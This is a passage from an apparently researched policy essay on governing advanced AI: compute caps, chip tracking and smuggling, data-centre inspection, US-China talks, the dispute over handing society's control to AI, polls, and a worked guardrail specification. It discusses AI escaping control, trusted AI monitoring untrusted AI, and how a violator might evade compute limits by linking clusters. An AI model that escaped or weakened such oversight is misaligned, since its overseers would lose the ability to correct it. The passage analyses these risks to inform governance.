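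*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* treats the brain's computation as an upper limit on what such an AI would need. Estimates of that computation differ enormously, but a common one is 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that speed, a brain would perform about 6 × 10²³ operations over 20 years. Sixteen H100s could do as many in about 15 months, so a cluster that MIRI's agreement would leave unregistered could supply even this upper limit. The calculation covers only the hardware, and nobody knows what program to run on it.

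The history of language models gives some reason to doubt that small clusters will be enough. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) starts from an estimate that AI training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers removed important innovations from small models one at a time to measure what each contributed. Together, the innovations they tested explained less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated that others in the literature would add less than another tenfold.

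Most of the rest came from innovations that save more as models get bigger, according to MIT FutureTech's research summary *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. A developer with a small cluster would gain much less from the same published methods than a leading company does. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest advances also needed a lot of computation to develop and test. A cap on computation would therefore also slow the savings that weaken it.

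The same evidence counts against Plan A, which would let the number of chips grow while holding back new algorithms. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calls it moderate evidence that limits on algorithms will not work unless governments limit computation too.

This research doesn't refute Byrnes, because it covers improvements to language models and he expects something else to replace them. His critics ask why nobody has found the better method after decades of work and billions of dollars. He concedes that profitable technologies rarely appear long after they first became possible, but offers a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases. He guesses that AGI will take another 5 to 25 years. The brain shows that an efficient method exists, but not that researchers are close to finding it or that it would run well on a graphics card. His numbers are therefore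 much less certain than his general point.

Byrnes also raises a problem for redirection in particular. Researchers who want to replace language models often describe their work as more controllable or more robust, and a campaign against language models may bring them support. If Byrnes is right, a government that moved money away from today's large models could end up funding the most dangerous research. The proposals to redesign AI need to be examined for this risk, even when their backers are sincere.

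AI itself could speed up the search for a more efficient method. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that if AI systems improve their own software quickly enough, hardware limits will no longer hold them back, and rules that were adequate at first could soon fail. A cap on training is therefore most useful if governments adopt it before AI can do most AI research.

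### What enforcers could use now

Governments already have some means of enforcing a limit, but they designed most of them for other purposes.

| Means | In use in November 2026 | Only designed or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking | Export licences, and location software that customers may choose to install | A worldwide register, and chips that stop working without a code |
| Inspection of data centres | Outside tests of models, with the developer's consent | Checks on what the chips are computing |
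| Reporting by staff | Legal protection in some places | Asylum and protection under a treaty |
| Liability | Ordinary negligence and product law | Strict liability aimed at autonomous general systems |

Chip tracking is the most developed method. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that American companies need a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China, and that the most powerful chip they can get a licence for is Nvidia's second-tier H200. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in other countries' data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need a licence to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the company has its headquarters in the United States.

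That exemption shows how far export control is from a worldwide limit. The rule is meant to keep chips away from one rival, and it doesn't reveal how American companies use theirs. Smugglers also evade it. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At about $31,000 each, that is roughly 5,000 chips, enough for more than 300 clusters of 16.

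Export controls may make a later agreement harder to verify. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chip industry, though he thought that industry was probably many years behind. Inspectors who planned to track chips from one Taiwanese manufacturer would need access to Chinese factories as well.

Data-centre inspection is still mostly a proposal. Companies let outside organisations test some of their models, and in September several promised to admit more evaluators, but no inspector has the right to find out what a data centre is computing. In 2026 the MIRI Technical Governance Team published a study of how to catch secret training that a developer spreads over many sites, and another on side channels, the indirect routes by which information can leak out of a data centre. Side channels matter because neither country will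 admit the other's monitoring equipment if it could leak trade or military secrets.

A violator who linked eight clusters of 16 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three months, instead of the two years one cluster would need, if the slow connections between them caused no delay. In practice the connections would slow training considerably, and eight sites are harder to hide than one.

Staff may be the best source of information about a hidden project, especially a large one. If 50 people worked on it for three years, and each had an independent 2 per cent chance per year of reporting it, the chance that at least one would report it is about 95 per cent. With five people, it is only 26 per cent. A government could also choose people who were unlikely to talk. Since January 2026, California has protected certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks, but such a law would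 not help an engineer in a secret military laboratory.

Liability applies only to known companies, and usually only after harm occurs. New European Union rules, which member states must apply from December 2026, treat software as a product, so someone injured by a defective AI system will not have to prove that its maker was careless. The rules should encourage safer commercial products but, unlike Aguirre's proposal, they do not single out autonomous general systems.

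Within a few years, governments with enough inspectors could probably prevent known companies from doing very large training runs, because such runs need many chips in places that are hard to hide. Governments are much less likely to be able to stop customers from turning tools into agents. If Byrnes's more efficient AI is possible, chip controls would work only until somebody found out how to build it.

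### Talks between the United States and China

Any worldwide limit needs the United States and China, and their governments are at least talking. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that, before President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. That exchange would add to the incident channel they had agreed on in September.

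After the meeting on 19 November, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. This goes further than the November 2024 understanding between President Biden and Xi that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It also draws a line between tools and agents, which is difficult to check because an outside observer would find it hard to tell whether an officer had made a decision or only approved one. Branwen saw signs in the American drone programme that operational pressure was leading the people in charge to approve decisions without scrutiny.

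Neither government has agreed to limit training, count chips or admit inspectors. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi has called for more international cooperation, but he wants much of it to take the form of open-source AI, which would mean no one could recall capable models after their release. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the disputes over chips also continue, and China has threatened to retaliate against the November restrictions. The two presidents plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

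A channel for reporting incidents can lead to broader agreements. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963, signed their first treaty limiting nuclear missiles in 1972, and agreed to inspect each other's missile sites in 1987. Governments that wanted to cap AI training could not take so long. If the computation needed for a given ability kept falling by even a factor of 3 each year, it would fall almost 20,000-fold in nine years, the time between the hotline and the first treaty.

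## What makes an alternative desirable, and who decides?

Even if governments could enforce a distinction between permitted and forbidden AI, they would still need a reason to want the permitted kind. An alternative might avoid catastrophe, produce good outcomes, or keep later choices open. A proposal can achieve one of these and fail at another, although people often treat them as the same.

### Three standards

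In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill asks how people could improve the future if they survive, and accepts that some of his suggestions may conflict with reducing the risk of extinction. His suggestions include steering civilisation towards a better path and delaying events that could commit it to any one path. In later work, he uses "viatopia" to mean a state from which good futures stay reachable. People who disagree about the best society could still agree to aim for viatopia, since they could leave that question for later.

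Pursuing good outcomes can also make a catastrophe more likely. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, gives the example of gene therapies, many of which use modified viruses. Biologists who learn to control these viruses to treat patients also learn things that could make a virus more dangerous. The Arc Institute tried to limit the danger by excluding viruses that infect people, animals and plants from the training data for Evo 2, its AI model of genomes. Nielsen thinks others could easily undo this by training the model further.

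He also doubts that experts will foresee every danger. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb that they expected to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had misjudged one of its ingredients. His greatest worry about superintelligence is that it might discover a cheap, simple way to end civilisation. Making AI obey its users would not remove this danger, because a user might ask for such a method.

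A safe monopoly on superintelligence could produce good outcomes but leave the public no say in how it is used. Suppose a single company builds a superintelligence that never escapes control, cures most diseases and pays everyone an income. The company's board decides what the system may do and prevents anyone else from building one. This would avoid catastrophe and benefit many people. But voters could not replace the board, and nobody could correct its mistakes about what makes a good life.

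MacAskill thinks that whoever controlled superintelligence might become something like a world government, because AI could soon do more than 99 per cent of the economy's work. According to TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, named two ways AI could go really wrong: people could lose control of it, or one person, company or country could become far too powerful.

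A rough calculation can compare a safe monopoly with a riskier plan that spreads power:

value = chance of avoiding catastrophe × average value of what follows.

Suppose a future is worth 100 without serious mistakes, 20 with a lasting one, and nothing after a catastrophe. Any plan has a 50 per cent chance of starting with a serious mistake. The monopoly carries a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe but never corrects its mistakes, so it is worth 0.99 × 60, or about 59. The other plan carries a 10 per cent risk, but people correct 70 per cent of the mistakes, so the chance of a lasting one falls to 15 per cent and the plan is worth 0.9 × 88, or about 79. These numbers are invented. Someone who doubted that people would correct their mistakes would prefer the monopoly.

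To keep choices open, MacAskill suggests that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law to lapse after 19 years. A more recent example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Other countries joined the United States more readily because the first terms were temporary.

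An expiry date is riskier for a halt. If MIRI's treaty lapsed after five years unless the United States and China both renewed it, either could restart the race by doing nothing. Under the actual draft, either could instead prolong the halt forever, so negotiators have to choose which risk to accept.

### The dispute over handing over control

People could also lose their choices without a monopoly or a rebellious AI. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gives an example in *The Silent Consensus*, a Hyperdimensional essay he wrote in his own name. He imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate money better than people can. Human managers would only slow it down, so its owners would have a strong incentive to let the AI decide. If most companies did the same, people would lose much of their power over the economy without anyone planning it.

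Competition could make this happen quickly. Suppose one company has its managers approve every important decision and grows by 10 per cent a year, while a rival of the same size leaves those decisions to AI and grows by 50 per cent. After about seven and a half years the rival would be ten times as large.

Ball uses "silent consensus" to mean the belief that people will inevitably give up their leading role in the world, or that it is very hard to imagine how they could keep it. Critics call the plan to let AI take charge "handoverism". Ball rejects this plan but admits that it is hard to describe how people would stay in control alongside far more intelligent machines.

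In November 2026, other leaders rejected handing control to AI. According to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*, Altman wrote that people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence, and that this requirement "should ultimately constrain AI progress". Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reported that he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also opposed a gradual transfer of control. Altman thought it would be "very bad" if companies treated the next four years like the last four.

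Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* also quotes him as finding it hard to imagine people controlling a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. The next day he added that this path "is not inevitable", as ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reported, and pointed to Meta's delay of its Muse model. Berkeley statistician William Fithian agreed with much of this but told his followers to notice that Wang did not promise Meta would slow down or ask the government to intervene, according to Common Dreams.

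The accusation was mainly against Anthropic. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported from unnamed sources that some Anthropic employees believe people should eventually hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also cited an old company slide that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box", and several remarks by Dario Amodei. In February he said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He also thought democracies might one day need fully autonomous weapons. In a 2024 essay he suggested that AI systems might distribute resources according to what they thought worth rewarding in humans. But he had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

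Amodei called the accusation "absurd" in a long reply, reprinted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He compared government by AI to autocracy, whose defenders have always claimed that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He argued that people should keep their self-determination even if this were true. He considered the automation of particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, a separate issue. His views on it are mixed, and he would consider limits on AI that builds its own successors and on uses that eliminate too many jobs too quickly. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

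Anthropic's chief defended his earlier comment about weapons by pointing out that the company had refused to let customers use its current models in autonomous weapons, despite legal threats. He did not mention his remark about life-critical decisions or the passage about AI distributing resources. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) was therefore only partly right to report that he did not address his previous remarks.

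Amodei's public record doesn't support the claim that he wants AI to govern, and outsiders can't check what the unnamed sources said about his staff. But governing and doing tasks are harder to separate than he suggests. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) also raises this difficulty. Anthropic said Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of its code in September. If engineers could no longer understand or replace that work, they would have lost some control over the company, even though nobody had asked Claude to run it. In practice, people can check whether they still have the time, knowledge and authority to overrule an AI system, and whether they could carry on without it afterwards.

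Zvi Mowshowitz thought the report about Anthropic was uncharitable and that Amodei's reply matched his own earlier statements. Mowshowitz criticizes all the leading companies, writing that most of their leaders know people don't want a handover, but that these leaders have nothing better to offer: "The Plan is No Plan." He considers the alternatives he has seen either worse or too unstable to last, except for not building superintelligence at all.

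One of Mowshowitz's examples comes from the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants people to use well-aligned AI to monitor and contain AI they can't trust. For this to work, the trusted systems must stay ahead of the untrusted ones, which must stay too weak to endanger the world. According to Mowshowitz, that would require a cap on the speed of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

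Other proposals partly support the charge that there is "no plan". MIRI and Aguirre would avoid a handover by not building the systems that could take over, and Plan A would only postpone a handover. Drexler does describe how people could direct very capable AI, so the charge is too strong, but he doesn't explain how to stop a competitor from saving time by removing the people who direct it.

### What the public wants

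Amodei wants democratic control of AI, and polls give some idea of how Americans might use it. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported an AP-NORC Center survey of 2,140 adults, conducted from 24 to 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) gave further results. In October, ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked members of Ipsos's KnowledgePanel about AI's effects, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

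| Poll | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | Pace of AI development | "Too fast" 64%, "about right" 27%, "too slow" 8% |
| AP-NORC | Importance of the government keeping AI under human control | "Extremely" or "very" important, about 80% |
| AP-NORC | Party more trusted to handle AI | Neither 39%, Democrats 23%, Republicans 21% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | Whether AI is good or bad for society | Bad 57%, good 42% |
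| ABC/Post/Ipsos | Risk that people lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI | "High risk" 62% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | Risk of human extinction | "High risk" 33% |

In the AP-NORC survey, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. If about a third of the sample were Republicans, the margin of error for them would be roughly five points, so the survey doesn't establish that most Republicans hold this view.

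A September poll found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*. In another study, more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, as Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*. Someone could hold both views, wanting slower progress on most AI and none on superintelligence. A more useful poll would ask about trade-offs, such as whether people would accept later cures for disease in return for a lower risk of catastrophe. It would also have to include people outside the United States, who share the risk.

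### Who could choose

Companies know their own systems best and can change course without waiting for a law. Altman thinks it is better for several of them to compete with different approaches than for one to dominate. But companies can't really choose a direction if they feel unable to slow the race safely by themselves. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that AI executives and researchers felt this way in September and were therefore asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the race.

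AI companies lack a mandate to make these decisions for everyone. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues that a democratic process would start with whether to build AGI at all. Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, once asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles that guide Claude. Anthropic could ignore their answers, and the exercise did not cover whether Claude should exist. Amodei's case against autocracy applies here, because a company could decide wisely and still have no right to decide for everyone.

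Governments can tax, fund and punish, and voters can replace elected ones. The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced in September would use several of these powers. It would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules were ready, and create a Cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology. But legislatures are slow, which is why Amodei said in February that he would not yet give them a role in writing Claude's principles. He also told CBS that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company. He prefers joint oversight by several democracies, which he expects to take years to arrange.

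A treaty could restrain countries that would otherwise race. MacAskill leans towards having superintelligence built by several countries together, or by one country that divides power widely within its borders. He argues that a guaranteed 80 per cent of an enormous gain is better than an 80 per cent chance of all of it and a 20 per cent chance of nothing. Choosing the members is difficult, though, because a group of democracies could not stop China from continuing alone, and a treaty that included China would give a veto to a government its own citizens can't vote out. Countries excluded from the talks would still be affected by the result.

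Citizens' assemblies bring together randomly chosen people who hear evidence and then make recommendations. Ireland convened 99 citizens to consider its ban on abortion, among other questions, and in a 2018 referendum two thirds of voters backed ending it. Members don't have shares to protect or elections to win. But they can't inspect a data centre, whoever picks their expert witnesses can influence them, and governments may ignore their recommendations. France asked 150 citizens for climate policies in 2019, then weakened or rejected many of their proposals.

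Amodei is right that no single body should decide everything. A hospital can choose its own software for writing up notes, since its patients and staff bear most of the consequences. National legislatures are better placed to decide about jobs and liability. A danger to the whole world needs an international agreement, however slow and imperfect, because one country can't consent for the others. Assemblies could advise at each level, provided governments had to respond publicly to their advice.

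### The proposals side by side

In this table, a dash marks a part that a proposal leaves blank, and "partly" marks one that it only outlines.

| Proposal | Goal | Permitted and forbidden | Test | Incentives | Enforcement | Who decides | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's halt | Prevent premature superintelligence | Small and existing models allowed, large training runs banned | Training FLOP | Partly: possible payments to chip owners | Chip register, inspections, sanctions, force | Council in which the US and China have vetoes | Partly: by consensus, with no fixed test for ending the halt |
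| Plan A | Delay superintelligence until it is safe | Approved methods allowed, superintelligence postponed | Partly: regulators judge safety arguments | Rapid growth and a citizen's dividend | Audits, public research, threat to destroy chips | Member countries | Partly: second pause at expert level, then no fixed date |
| OpenAI's limits | Keep people in control | Smarter models allowed within limits | Partly: perplexity and other evaluations, without values | Partly: shared standards | — | — | As safety methods and human abilities improve |
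| Aguirre's tools | Gain AI's benefits without replacing people | Tools allowed, autonomous general experts forbidden | Three properties and compute caps | Liability, exemptions, public funding | Licences and chip controls | National authorities, and countries jointly for the caps | Partly: a way to lift the caps but not lower them |
| Scientist AI | Capable AI without its own goals | Partly: describes what to build, bans nothing | Partly: a safety case nobody can yet calculate | Partly: donations and grants | — | — | — |
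| Guaranteed safe AI | Prove safety before use | Partly: describes what to build, bans nothing | Proof within a world model | Partly: research grants | — | — | — |
| Drexler's services | Gain AI's benefits without one autonomous agent | Partly: limited services, bans nothing | Partly: fixed tasks and budgets | Partly: existing models are enough | — | Users of each system | — |
| Pro-worker AI | Make human expertise more valuable | Supports some uses, bans few | Partly: whether a tool creates expert work | Taxes, grants, prizes, public purchasing | Tax and competition law | Governments, employers and workers | — |
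| Thayer's floor | Use computing power to serve people | At least 75% for customers | Partly: share of computing power | Partly: income from customers | Partly: evaluators under a voluntary accord | The president and companies | — |
| Buterin's d/acc | Build defences and disperse power | Defences supported, computing cut in an emergency | Partly: what counts as defensive is disputed | Funding for public goods | Liability and chips that need weekly approval | Three international bodies in an emergency | Partly: emergency limit lasts a year or two |
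| Narayanan and Kapoor's resilience | Limit harm as AI spreads | Few limits on models | Not needed for most models | Ordinary markets, public spending on defences | Partly: early warnings, protected whistleblowers | Ordinary lawmaking | As problems appear |

Researchers who propose new designs mostly don't say who would enforce and revise the rules. Those who propose a halt or slowdown answer these questions in more detail but offer fewer reasons to build anything different. Leaving enforcement open is not always a flaw, since Drexler's design, for example, forbids nothing and so needs no inspectors unless competition pushes users back to autonomous agents.

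### A worked specification for Scientist AI

Scientist AI is a good example because its design is detailed but leaves several parts unspecified. The specification below was written for this report and is not a plan from Bengio or LawZero. Its numbers are illustrative. It covers one use, a guardrail that checks AI agents in hospitals and power grids.

1. The goal. Within five years, every agent that can take a dangerous action in these services works behind a guardrail that has no goals of its own.
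2. What is permitted and forbidden. Companies may develop both agents and guardrails. Hospitals and grid operators may not let an agent take a dangerous action, such as changing a drug dose or disconnecting a power line, unless a certified guardrail has checked it.
3. The test. The developer's records must confirm that it trained the guardrail on fixed data and never rewarded it for what happened after an answer. In a secret trial, the guardrail must stop all of 300 harmful actions and allow all of 30,000 harmless ones. By the 3 ÷ n rule, testers could then be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 1 per cent of such harmful actions, and equally confident that it blocks fewer than one in 10,000 harmless ones.
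4. Incentives. Governments promise to spend $2 billion a year for five years on guardrails that pass, with no more than half going to one supplier. At a 30 per cent profit margin, a company with half the sales would earn $1.5 billion. Spending $1 billion on development would be worthwhile if it had more than a two-in-three chance of winning that share.
5. Enforcement. Inspectors may examine training records and repeat the trial without notice. A developer that falsifies its records loses its contracts, and an operator that switches off a guardrail is strictly liable for any harm.
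6. Who decides. The legislature lists the dangerous actions and sets the acceptable error rates, after publicly answering the recommendations of 150 randomly chosen citizens. A standards agency runs the trials. Companies may give evidence but have no vote.
7. When the rules change. The agency reviews the test every year, and at once if a guardrail misses a serious harm. The law expires after five years unless the legislature renews it, but the ban on unchecked actions continues for a sixth year, so that a delayed vote does not remove it overnight.

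This plan could make critical services safer, and later legislatures could easily change it. It would not stop a company from building superintelligence elsewhere, so anyone whose main fear is superintelligence would have to add a limit on training. The trial would cover only the kinds of harm its designers thought of. If no developer passed, doctors and engineers would keep making the dangerous decisions themselves.
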